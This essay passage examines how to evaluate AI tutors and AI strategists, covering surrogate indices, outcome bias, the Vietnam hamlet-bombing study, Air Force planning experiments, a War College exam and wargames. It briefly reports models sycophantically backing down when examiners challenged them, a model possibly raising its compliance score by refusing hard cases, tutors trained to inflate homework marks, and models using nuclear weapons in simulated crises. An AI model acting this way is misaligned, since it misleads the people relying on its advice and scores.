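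Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example that fits a tutor well. Let U be a pupil's motivation, which nobody measures, and let W be 1 for pupils who have the tutor and 0 for those who don't. The homework score is S = W + U, so the tutor adds 1 point. The later outcome is Y = S + U, because motivation also helps pupils later in life. In older records without the tutor, S equals U, so Y = 2S and each homework point goes with 2 units of the outcome. The surrogate index therefore predicts that the tutor will add 2 units, but the tutor adds only 1 because it doesn't change motivation.

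*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind lead to overestimates. Statisticians have developed methods to handle them, but the method in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) still requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogates.

### Six quarters instead of nine years

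Athey and colleagues tested their method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California that started in the 1980s. A lottery in Riverside county assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers recorded everyone's employment for 36 quarters. The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years.

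The test was whether early data could have predicted this result. Athey and colleagues hid the later outcomes in Riverside and learned the surrogate index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The table compares the predictions with a cruder method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue unchanged:

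| Quarters of data | Early effect carried forward (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Actual nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the surrogate index came very close to the nine-year result. Assuming that the early effect would last would have overstated the nine-year effect by more than 80 per cent, because the programme's effect faded. The index could allow for this fading before it happened because it used older records of how early employment usually relates to outcomes over nine years.

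The prediction was also more precise than the direct measurement. Athey and colleagues put the reduction in standard errors at 35 per cent in their summary, but the figures in their results, 0.6 points against 1.2, imply a reduction of half. The index is more precise because it excludes later influences on employment that are unrelated to the surrogates, such as an illness in year seven. But the standard error doesn't include the error from a false assumption. After two quarters, the index predicted a gain of 3.3 points, with a margin of 0.6 either way, when the true effect was about twice as large.

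The test was easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. Those quarters contribute 11.7 × 6/36, or about 2 points, to the average, so almost a third of the effect had already happened when the prediction was made. A tutor's evaluators don't have this advantage when predicting a 15-year-old's earnings at 30, because none of those earnings have happened yet.

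Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could check the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, the treatment added almost nothing to the prediction of employment in Riverside (0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8), as surrogacy requires. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than similar people elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. The predicted treatment effect may still have been accurate because a shift that affects the treated and control groups equally cancels out when we subtract one from the other.

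Nobody could have run these checks in the second year of the programme. Unless we assume surrogacy, the six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in past trials. A match in past job-training trials might justify using six quarters of employment data to evaluate the next job-training programme, but it would not justify using homework marks to judge an AI tutor.

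### When the tutor does the homework

Suppose each homework point has gone with 100 dollars of later yearly earnings, and an AI tutor adds 8 points. The surrogate index predicts a gain of:

8 × 100 = 800 dollars a year

But suppose 6 of the 8 points were the tutor's own work. The pupil's skill has risen by 2 points, which are worth:

(8 − 6) × 100 = 200 dollars a year

The surrogacy assumption fails because the same homework mark predicts different earnings depending on whether the pupil had the tutor. A pupil who scores 78 with the tutor has the skill of a pupil who scores 72 without it, and will earn 600 dollars less than an unaided pupil who also scores 78. Strictly, the comparability assumption fails too, because the older records contain no pupils with AI-assisted marks. Replacing those records with newer ones from pupils without AI wouldn't help, since these pupils also do their homework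 without help.

Even 200 dollars may be too high. If half of the 100 dollars per point reflects motivation, as in Chen's example, the 2 points of skill are worth only 100 dollars. The index can also predict a gain when the pupil will lose money, which is an example of the surrogate paradox. Suppose a tutor adds 15 points of its own work while the pupil's skill drops by 3. Homework marks rise by 12 points, so at 100 dollars per point the index predicts a gain of 1,200 dollars, but the pupil will lose 300. The Turkish students who solved more problems with GPT-4 and then did worse in the exam showed the first stage of this paradox.

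AI help is especially likely to break surrogacy because it can produce the work that evaluators measure. A smaller class or a better textbook raises homework marks mostly by teaching the pupil something, but a language model can write the essay, the code or the job application while the user learns nothing. The older records include some homework done by parents, so the figure of 100 dollars already allows for that help, but those records don't include a helper that is available for every exercise at any hour.

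The gap can widen if a developer also trains the tutor to raise homework marks. Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem in advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without making anyone want the product.

Personal assistants are a less clear-cut case. Suppose couples who write each other calm messages during quarrels have tended to stay together. An assistant that drafts calm messages improves this measure without making its user calmer. The partner still reads a calm message, which may itself help, whereas nobody benefits from a homework mark if the tutor did the work. Some of the predicted effect is probably real, but data from couples who wrote their own messages can't show how much.

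### Predictions checked against nine trials

The California test covered one programme. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the same kind of test on nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the trials had followed participants for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues calculated the real effect from the long-term outcomes, then hid those outcomes and predicted the effect with a surrogate index.

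On average, the predictions understated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, and this happened with every statistical method, from simple regression to machine learning. Bernard and colleagues attribute this to missing surrogates and errors in the prediction model. For example, if a cash grant also improves a child's social skills but nobody measures them, the index misses any later benefit from those skills.

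The predictions were much more precise than the real measurements, with standard errors 52 per cent as large on average. To weigh this gain against the bias, we can add the squares of the two kinds of error:

typical error² = bias² + standard error²

If the long-term measurement has a standard error of 0.10 SD and no bias, its typical error is 0.10 SD. The index has a standard error of 0.052 SD and a bias of 0.05 SD, which gives a typical error of about 0.07 SD. The prediction is therefore more accurate than the measurement, and it is available years earlier. The accuracy advantage disappears when the measurement's standard error is below about 0.059 SD. A trial that assigns pupils individually reaches that precision with about 580 pupils in each group.

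For AI tutors, a bias of 0.05 SD is large. Khan Academy and Khanmigo together produced a gain of about 0.06 SD a year in the Tennessee trial, so a bias of this size could hide nearly all of the effect or make it look almost twice as large.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That may be sound for a cash grant, because the surrogates mostly miss further benefits. It would be dangerous for an AI tutor judged by homework marks, because the marks don't show that the tutor did some of the work. The direction of the error depends on what the treatment does outside the surrogates, so an evaluator can't correct every prediction by adding 0.05 SD.

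A good fit to the older data isn't much reassurance either. Bernard and colleagues didn't find that their main method was less biased when its model predicted outcomes in those data more accurately. They found some evidence that predictions were better for simpler treatments, but it was unclear whether longer horizons made them worse.

### How far a false assumption can move the answer

An evaluator who isn't sure that surrogacy holds can calculate how the result would change if it didn't. Fan and colleagues do this with Kendall's tau, which here measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how strongly the treatment and the long-term outcome are associated among people with the same surrogates and background. A value of 0 means surrogacy holds. A positive value means treated people do better than their surrogates predict, so the surrogate index understates the effect, while a negative value means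 it overstates the effect.

In one simulation by Fan and colleagues, the surrogate index gives an effect of 1, and Kendall's tau has to fall below about −0.55 before the true effect becomes negative, so the conclusion that the effect is positive is fairly robust. The conclusion from their example with real data is much more fragile. In that example, a programme in Pakistan gave productive assets to randomly chosen households, with 446 households in the treated group and 408 in the control group. Fan and colleagues used five measures taken after two years, such as consumption and food security, to predict the value of each household's assets after three years.

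If surrogacy holds exactly, the predicted effect can't be distinguished from zero. Once Kendall's tau exceeds about 0.03, the effect becomes significantly positive, and nobody could rule out such a weak relationship in advance. At the extremes, the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 131.8 dollars to a gain of 148.8, so even for a prediction covering a single year, it was unclear whether the programme made households richer or poorer.

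Knowing the direction of the error narrows the range of possible long-term effects. Fan and colleagues give the example of class size. If the effects of smaller classes that test scores miss can only raise earnings, the surrogate estimate is the lowest possible value for the total effect on earnings. For a tutor that does some of the homework, the surrogate estimate is the highest possible value, unless the tutor also builds skills that homework marks don't reflect.

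Fan and colleagues also dispute Athey and colleagues' claim that if the outcome can take any value, then without surrogacy the data can't rule out any effect, however large. Fan and colleagues reply that the older records limit how large the effect can be. Suppose people with a certain score earned either 28,000 or 32,000 dollars, equally often, and half of the people with that score in the new trial got the treatment. At one extreme, all the treated people earn 32,000 dollars and all the others earn 28,000, so the treatment can make a difference of at most 4,000 dollars among people with that score. This reasoning looks right, as long as comparability holds.

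Comparability may not hold with an AI tutor, and then even these worst-case bounds can be wrong. Suppose everyone with the same homework mark in the older records earned the same amount. The upper and lower bounds would then both be 800 dollars, although the true effect in our example is 200. No pupil in those records had a mark that an AI had raised, so we can't learn from them what such a pupil will earn. Fan and colleagues are developing a separate analysis for failures of comparability, which evaluators of AI tutors may need more than these bounds.

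### What technology companies learned from past experiments

Large online platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year. Most last a couple of weeks, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities had learned from comparing early and late effects.

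The experts largely agreed that effects seldom change sign. In 95 per cent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The experts also found that a complicated index often predicts the long-term measure no better than an early reading of the same measure, such as first-week activity used to predict activity at six months. These findings are consistent with the California result, where carrying the early effect forward gave the right sign but nearly twice the right size, because the companies mostly judged whether a measure led to the right decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

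The exceptions are more relevant to the worries about AI assistants. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years. YouTube did the reverse and showed fewer trashy videos. Viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. An assistant that flatters its users could likewise increase use at first and reduce it later, and a two-week test would show only the increase.

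The Netflix figure is limited evidence that short-term measures predict long-term results in education. Two months is a short time in a pupil's schooling, and most platform experiments make small changes to a familiar product. The companies also want to predict activity or revenue, which are themselves only proxies when evaluating a tutor or an assistant.

The experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary user records, because active users differ from others in ways that no record captures. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. To use past experiments, the evaluator treats each one as a single data point, pairing its early effect with its late effect, and fits a line through the points. *Many Hands Make Light Work*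 (2026) argues that working with these averages relaxes the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. But the method needs at least as many experiments as there are early measurements, and usually many more. Two weeks of daily measurements would require at least 14 long experiments, and evaluators of AI tutors have only a handful of trials that lasted a year or more.

Chance can also make early and late effects correlate across experiments. If an experiment's treatment group happens to include unusually active users, both effects will look good even if the treatment did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves, then take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, so that a chance imbalance in one half doesn't affect both estimates.

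Past experiments are also a poor guide to unusual products. Companies stop clearly harmful experiments early, so they have little data on how a surrogate behaves when a treatment does damage. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term result once people try to raise it. One expert described how activity on day 7 might predict activity on day 60 until a company starts sending a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues note that permanent changes break the usual surrogacy assumption because the changes keep affecting users after the early measurement. A tutor that a school keeps using raises the same problem. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) extends surrogates to such cases by requiring them to capture the effect of earlier treatment on later outcomes at every stage. Its estimates were better with a fuller set of surrogates.

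A surrogate that worked in one trial may fail in the next. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) recommends checking how the surrogate's errors vary across many trials. Suppose a surrogate was right on average across ten trials of AI tutors, but was off by up to 0.10 SD in individual trials. If it predicts a gain of 0.15 SD for a new tutor, the true gain could easily be 0.05 or 0.25 SD.

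### Checks that an evaluator can run

The most useful check is to test people without the AI. In the homework example, a test taken without the tutor would show a gain of 2 points instead of 8. The evaluator then has to use older results on a similar test to estimate how test scores relate to earnings, because a test point may be worth more or less than a homework point. For an assistant, the evaluator could observe how users handle a disagreement without it, or ask the people they disagreed with.

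Several surrogates are better than one if they capture different effects. An unaided mathematics test, school attendance and a teacher's rating of effort would capture more of a tutor's effects than any one of them alone. Adding marks for other work that pupils did with AI would repeat the original fault of measuring assisted work.

Evaluators should also follow a small group for years. They should choose its members by lottery from both the tutor group and the control group, and do so before the trial starts. The outcomes of this group can then correct the prediction for everyone else, a technique called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

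actual effect in the small group + (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect in the small group)

Suppose the index predicts a gain of 800 dollars for everyone and 750 dollars for the small group whose outcomes are known, and that group's actual gain is 150 dollars. The corrected estimate is 150 + (800 − 750) = 200 dollars. If the index is wrong by the same amount for both, the error cancels out. But the corrected estimate is less precise, because it depends on chance variation in the small group's outcomes.

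Chen compared this method with the surrogate index in simulations and in real marketing experiments. In one experiment, an e-mail campaign with 64,000 customers, Chen hid most of the outcomes. The surrogate index was off by about 25 per cent, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 7 per cent of the time. A statistical check for disagreement between the two methods found one in only 11 per cent of attempts. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence that a surrogate is reliable, though failing it is a good reason to distrust one. Chen recommends making the corrected estimate the main result and reporting the surrogate index alongside it.

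The corrected method becomes unreliable when the outcome is rare, so an evaluator can't use it with a small group to estimate how often an assistant contributes to a suicide attempt. It also fails if the evaluator follows only the first people to join and the effect changes later, which is likely when the developer keeps replacing the model.

Until the small group's results arrive, the evaluator can put bounds on the gain in yearly earnings. If k of the 8 homework points are the tutor's own work, the gain is 100 × (8 − k) dollars. Suppose the evaluator estimates from the chat logs that k is between 3 and 7. The gain is then between 100 and 500 dollars. If motivation could account for up to half of the link between homework and earnings, the lower bound falls to 50 dollars.

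## Judging strategic advice when a campaign happens once

Evaluators of an AI tutor can correct a doubtful prediction by following a few hundred pupils for years. Evaluators of an AI strategist have no such group to follow. If a headquarters takes a model's advice on a blocked strait and ships are sailing a month later, the evaluators have a result from only one campaign.

One result isn't worthless, but it is weak evidence. Suppose good advice leads to success in 70 per cent of campaigns and poor advice in 40 per cent, and we start with no idea which kind the model gives. After a success, the probability that the advice was good rises from 50 per cent to:

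0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4) ≈ 64 per cent

After a failure it falls to 33 per cent. To tell the two kinds of advice apart as reliably as in a normal trial, an evaluator would need about 40 comparable campaigns with each.

The enemy also adapts, so a test against an opponent that doesn't can be misleading. Suppose the strait has two channels and the enemy can mine only one. A convoy has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the clear channel and a 40 per cent chance of getting through the mined one. If the designers of an exercise always mine the southern channel, a model that always recommends the northern one succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A real enemy would soon notice and mine the northern channel, cutting the model's success rate to 40 per cent. A model that picks each channel with equal probability succeeds 65 per cent of the time whichever one the enemy mines, but it scores lower in the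 exercise.

People also disagree about what a campaign is for. The shipping companies may be content once their ships can sail, while the foreign ministry wants a treaty. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that in Vietnam the US Army preferred to measure enemy deaths and ammunition used, whereas the Marine Corps measured its work with local communities. Unless evaluators write the aims down in advance, it is tempting to judge the campaign by whichever aim it achieved. Secrecy makes this harder to check, since outsiders may never see what the adviser knew, what it recommended or which plans the staff rejected.

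### Good decisions with bad results

A plan with a 70 per cent chance of success will fail three times in ten, even if it was the best one available. People show outcome bias when they give a decision's result more weight than is justified as evidence of the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Some participants read that the man recovered and others that he died. All of them had the information the physician had, but those who read that he recovered rated the decision as better. When asked, participants said that results should not affect such ratings, although results had affected theirs.

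The usual remedy is to have experts judge the strategist's plan without knowing how the campaign ended. They need a record of the information the model had at the time, the alternatives it considered and the probability of success it assigned to each. This record is easier to keep for an AI, because staff can save the complete exchange, while a general's reasons may survive only in memoirs.

But experts can share the strategist's mistakes. If they and the strategist all believe that the enemy will give in after a week of air strikes, the experts will give good marks to a plan that relies on this. A run of failures may be the first sign that the belief is wrong, so evaluators who ignored results entirely would lose their best chance of noticing.

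### Arguing about what did not happen

Most judgements of past strategy are counterfactual arguments. Somebody claims that the strait would have reopened sooner, or with fewer deaths, if the government had negotiated instead of escorting convoys. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six tests for such claims:

| Test | Applied to the strait |
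|---|---|
| State exactly what changes and what follows | "Talks in March would have reopened the strait by May", not "diplomacy would have worked" |
| Keep the assumptions compatible with each other | If the enemy comes to the talks because it fears the fleet, the fleet can't have stayed at home |
| Change as little known history as possible | The cabinet was split, so one changed vote is enough; a different government on the other side is not a small change |
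| Fit established theory | The enemy must have a reason to keep the agreement |
| Fit known statistics | Similar blockades should sometimes have ended through talks |
| Derive something else that can be checked | If the enemy was ready to talk, its archives should contain instructions to its diplomats |

These tests are good at exposing careless arguments. The last is especially useful because it turns a claim about an imaginary past into a search for real documents, though the documents may not be released for decades. The statistical test is weakest where strategists need it most, because there may be only a handful of similar blockades, each different in some important way.

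Two opposite claims can also pass every test. One historian argues that talks would have ended the blockade, another that they would have given the enemy time to lay more mines, and both have a plausible theory and a few precedents. Long chains of events deserve particular suspicion, because historians can easily find every step convincing and forget to multiply the probabilities. Suppose talks could lead to a truce, the truce to a withdrawal and the withdrawal to a treaty. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 51 per cent chance.

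### What a rounding rule revealed in Vietnam

A war happens once, but it contains thousands of smaller decisions, and chance sometimes determines a few of them. Dell and Querubin found such a case in the American bombing of South Vietnam, where the United States was trying to build a stable non-communist state against an insurgency led by the Viet Cong. American commanders argued that heavy firepower would weaken the insurgents, who often lived among villagers. Critics replied that it would kill civilians and drive survivors to join the insurgency. Comparing bombed hamlets with others can't settle the question, because planners tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already growing.

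From July 1969, American advisers collected answers to 169 questions about security, politics and economics in each hamlet. A computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic it began by treating five classes as equally likely, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), and used Bayes's rule to update their probabilities with each answer. An A was worth 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E. If the answers made A 60 per cent likely, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, the hamlet's score on that topic was:

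0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.5

The computer rounded this up to 5. If the probabilities had been 59, 31 and 10 per cent, it would have rounded the score of 4.49 down to 4. It then combined the rounded topic scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade. Planners got only this grade for each hamlet, and they considered it, among other things, when assigning air strikes.

Two nearly identical hamlets could therefore get different grades. Dell and Querubin recalculated the unrounded scores from old data tapes and compared hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it, which served as the control group. The approximate chance of a strike near inhabited areas in a given month was:

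| Threshold between grades | Just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 10% |
| B and C | 25% | 30% |
| C and D | 50% | 50% |
| D and E | 55% | 75% |

Several checks support treating this as a natural experiment. Nobody in the field could have deliberately pushed a hamlet over a threshold, because the probabilities behind the questions were secret and the unrounded scores never left the computer. Hamlets on either side of a threshold had seen similar amounts of bombing and insurgent activity before they got their grades. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to planners, the thresholds made no difference to bombing. Dell and Querubin also found no immediate change in where ground troops operated. Security worsened mainly at the three thresholds where bombing jumped, as expected if bombing was the cause.

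To turn these small differences into an effect of bombing, Dell and Querubin used the same kind of division as in the earlier example of reminders to use a chatbot. From its grade until the Americans withdrew, a hamlet just below a threshold had strikes in 4.4 percentage points more months. Their estimates imply that it was also about 4.5 points more likely to have a local guerrilla squad. The average hamlet had strikes in 26 per cent of months, so the effect of going from no bombing to the average is:

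(4.5 / 4.4) × 26 ≈ 27 percentage points

The same calculation for other outcomes gives a consistent picture:

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political branch is active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
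| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

Bombing worked against the American aim on all of these measures, but the sizes of the effects are much less certain than their direction. The published standard errors imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 5 to 49 points for guerrilla squads and 2 to 47 for tax collection, and the increase in attacks is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The calculation also extrapolates from a 4.4-point difference in bombing to a 26-point one, which is reasonable only if the effect grows in proportion to the bombing.

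Other evidence suggests that advisers did not exaggerate insurgent activity to justify the bombing. Separately collected military records show more American operations near heavily bombed hamlets, and in opinion surveys people in hamlets just below the thresholds rated local security as worse.

### When bad results bring more of the same

The grades also created a feedback loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, advisers recorded the change, and the computer lowered the hamlet's next grade, which made planners more likely to bomb it again. Dell and Querubin found that a single rounded score could affect bombing for years because of this loop.

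Suppose one unnecessary strike leads, through a worse grade, to an average of half a strike in the next quarter, a quarter of a strike in the one after, and so on. The total is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 strikes

An evaluator who blamed the first error only for the first strike would miss half the harm. The loop could also make the targeting look accurate, because the computer had rated the hamlet insecure and the hamlet then became more insecure. An AI strategist that uses incident reports to recommend raids could get the same false confirmation if the raids provoke incidents.

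### What the hamlets can't show about the war

The rounding rule mattered only when planners were undecided. If they had good intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever the grade, so the results don't apply to such strikes. Advisers also collected no information in the roughly 3 per cent of hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled.

Comparing hamlets can't reveal effects of bombing in the South that every hamlet shared, such as any change in the enemy's willingness to negotiate or American voters' willingness to continue the war. Dell and Querubin looked for effects on neighbouring villages and found few, mostly in the same direction as the direct effects. The study is strong evidence that bombing near villages on limited intelligence strengthened the insurgency there, but it doesn't show that the United States would have won without bombing.

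A second comparison in the study comes closer to judging a whole strategy. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost military region, where it emphasised development projects and small units living in villages, while the Army commanded the region to the south and relied on firepower. Near the boundary, hamlets on the Marines' side had better schools and health care, and the Viet Cong attacked them less. People in the Marines' region, including those further from the boundary, thought better of the Americans and of the South Vietnamese government. The two services may have differed in other ways, though, and the main comparison included only 302 hamlets. Dell and Querubin stress that the comparison also doesn't show whether the Marines' approach was better than not intervening at all.

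Bombing may have different effects in other wars than it had in Vietnam. Dell and Querubin cite research on Chechnya in which insurgent attacks fell in villages after they were shelled. An AI strategist therefore shouldn't conclude from Vietnam that bombing always backfires.

### One score for a whole campaign

Critics of measurement in war often attack the hamlet grades. In a 2012 monograph, Ben Connable, an analyst at the research institute RAND, examined how American officials assessed progress in Vietnam and Afghanistan. *Embracing the Fog of War*, a review of the monograph in Strategic Studies Quarterly, summarises his argument. He argues that counterinsurgency depends on local conditions, but headquarters adds up counts from everywhere. In his view, officials in both wars chose doubtful measures, collected inaccurate and inconsistent numbers, and misread the totals.

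The reviewer adds a problem that better data wouldn't fix. Two hamlets might both report more roadside bombs, one because a retreating enemy is making its last effort and the other because new insurgents are moving in. Adding the counts together would be misleading even if each were perfectly accurate. The reviewer also worries that soldiers will work towards the numbers and end up "winning the metric but losing the campaign". For example, an internal Army report in 1970 found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that counting enemy dead in Vietnam encouraged troops to break the rules on whom they could attack.

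Connable's alternative is contextual assessment, according to Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012). Officials would interpret information in light of local conditions instead of averaging it across the country. After he finished writing, the Defense Department and the international force in Afghanistan changed their assessment methods, partly in ways he had asked for.

The history of the hamlet grades provides a good reply. Before the 169 questions were introduced, American district advisers graded each hamlet by their own impressions, a very local form of assessment. Two studies in 1968 found that these impressions didn't always match actual conditions, so the government ordered the questionnaire. Someone who knows a district well may still misjudge it because they are too close to it or too invested in its success.

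A former adviser claimed in a memoir that his colleagues filled in the forms hastily and inflated the scores to show progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common, but point out that scores tended to get worse during the years they studied, which doesn't fit steady inflation. Robert Komer, who ran the agency that collected the answers, wrote in 1970 that making full use of them might be left to academics. Almost half a century later, Dell and Querubin used this centrally collected data to show that the bombing was counterproductive. Local reports alone could hardly have shown this, because nobody in a single hamlet could see what would have happened if its grade had been slightly higher.

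The reviewer mainly objects that Connable's argument would apply to any war, not only counterinsurgency. That seems right, and the argument is too broad because headquarters that command hundreds of units need some way to compare them. The more serious fault in Vietnam was that planners used the same numbers to choose targets and to judge progress, without checking whether the strikes improved the numbers. An AI strategist will also need centrally collected data, and its evaluators should keep the raw answers as well as the summary grade.

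### Faster plans with fewer errors

Nobody has yet published a test of an AI strategist against the result of a real campaign. Armed forces instead test whether AI tools produce usable plans. The US Air Force ran three such experiments in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

In DASH-2, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold per plan. But some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. It takes an expert to spot such mistakes, so checking the plans uses up some of the time the AI saves. The developers had only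 two weeks to build their tools.

DASH-3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025 and involved tools from six companies and one Air Force team. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. The tools took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

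That comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. A fairer one would use the average tool or the best human team. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real equipment data and had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing, which the software retained but people forgot.

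The winning company had also cleaned every spreadsheet in advance and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real crisis, somebody would have to repeat that work each time the information changed. Organisers added the effects of weather by hand, which a tool had handled badly in DASH-2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

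Even 97 per cent leaves work for the staff. If each plan independently has a 3 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that a set of ten contains at least one flawed plan is:

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26 per cent

A plan is valid if the force could carry it out, which means the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapons suit the target and the timing works. A plan can be valid whether or not hitting the target brings the enemy closer to giving up. Most of the air strikes in Vietnam would presumably have met this standard.

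### An oral exam and 136 battles

The US Army War College tests broader strategic thinking in an oral exam for senior officers. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four commercial models the same exam by voice. The models had no access to the course materials. Three panels of examiners chose from the official questions, then challenged the answers with questions of their own.

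All four models passed. On a scale where an A+ is 4.33, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98 and the other three between 3.28 and 3.38. Boyce and colleagues report that Claude's lead is statistically significant, but their test seems to treat about 57 grades from only three panels as independent, which overstates the evidence. Claude did lead on every panel, so the ranking is plausible. The examiners also knew they were marking AI. One gave every model grades in the A range but, in a survey afterwards, predicted below-average to failing grades.

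The follow-up questions were more informative than the grades. When an examiner challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." Grok agreed at once that its answer was too tactical. Examiners noted that all the models gave way instead of defending a position. This matters a great deal because a commander about to make a mistake needs an adviser that will object. A headquarters could test for this by challenging both correct and wrong answers and counting how often the model backs down in each case.

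Boyce and colleagues say that the exam measures a command of strategic ideas, not the ability to make decisions when the stakes are high, so it is a proxy even for human officers. To use it as a surrogate for success in war, the War College would need evidence that students with higher grades later give better advice, and that the same relationship holds for AI. The second condition is doubtful because a model can learn the vocabulary of strategy from millions of pages without the decades of service that an officer taking the exam is assumed to have.

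In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models what to do. They discarded scenarios that a model seemed to remember. When a war was very large or lasted for years, they used a single local engagement from it, so the benchmark tests tactics more than strategy.

Three language models marked the answers from 0 to 1 on target selection, use of resources, timing and preservation of forces, using checklists that experts in military law had helped to design. Results got worse as the situation became more lopsided:

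| Model | Forces roughly equal | One side more than three times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The first three models in the table were also the judges, so each marked its own answers as well as the other models'. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces any bias this causes but doesn't remove it. The benchmark also checks whether recommendations comply with the laws of war, and compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. This check is useful whatever the outcome of a campaign, because a plan to attack a hospital is wrong even if it succeeds. But models refused to answer between 0.7 and 18.4 per cent of scenarios, and if the compliance rates cover only the answers they gave, a model could improve its rate by refusing the hardest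 cases.

The benchmark is made from real battles but doesn't use their results, which wouldn't help much. We know only what happened after the real commander's decision, so if the model recommends something else, the result of its advice is again a counterfactual. The checklist replaces that missing result with experts' beliefs about good tactics. If those beliefs are wrong, or right only against an enemy who doesn't adapt, a high score is little evidence that the advice would work.

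### Replaying the crisis in a game

A wargame can provide the comparison that a single campaign lacks. Players take the roles of the two sides, and umpires decide what follows from their moves. Evaluators could have several groups of officers play the same crisis over a strait, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI adviser, and compare the results. Because the opponents are people, they can adapt to the moves the AI recommends.

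The difficulty is running enough games. Suppose teams reopen the strait in 60 per cent of games with the adviser and 40 per cent without it. An evaluator would need about 95 games of each kind to detect that difference reliably, and experienced players are scarce. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, note that some games run only once or twice. They see much of a game's value in learning how and why players make their decisions, which the players explain in a discussion afterwards. Such discussions could show whether officers understood an AI adviser's advice, followed it blindly or ignored it.

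Language models can play hundreds of wargames overnight, which makes it tempting to use them in place of human players. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play nuclear crises against each other. According to Panda and Reddie's summary, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and threatened strategic nuclear use in 76 per cent. Some commentators concluded that AI would make real crises more dangerous, and others that it would make wargaming cheap and automatic.

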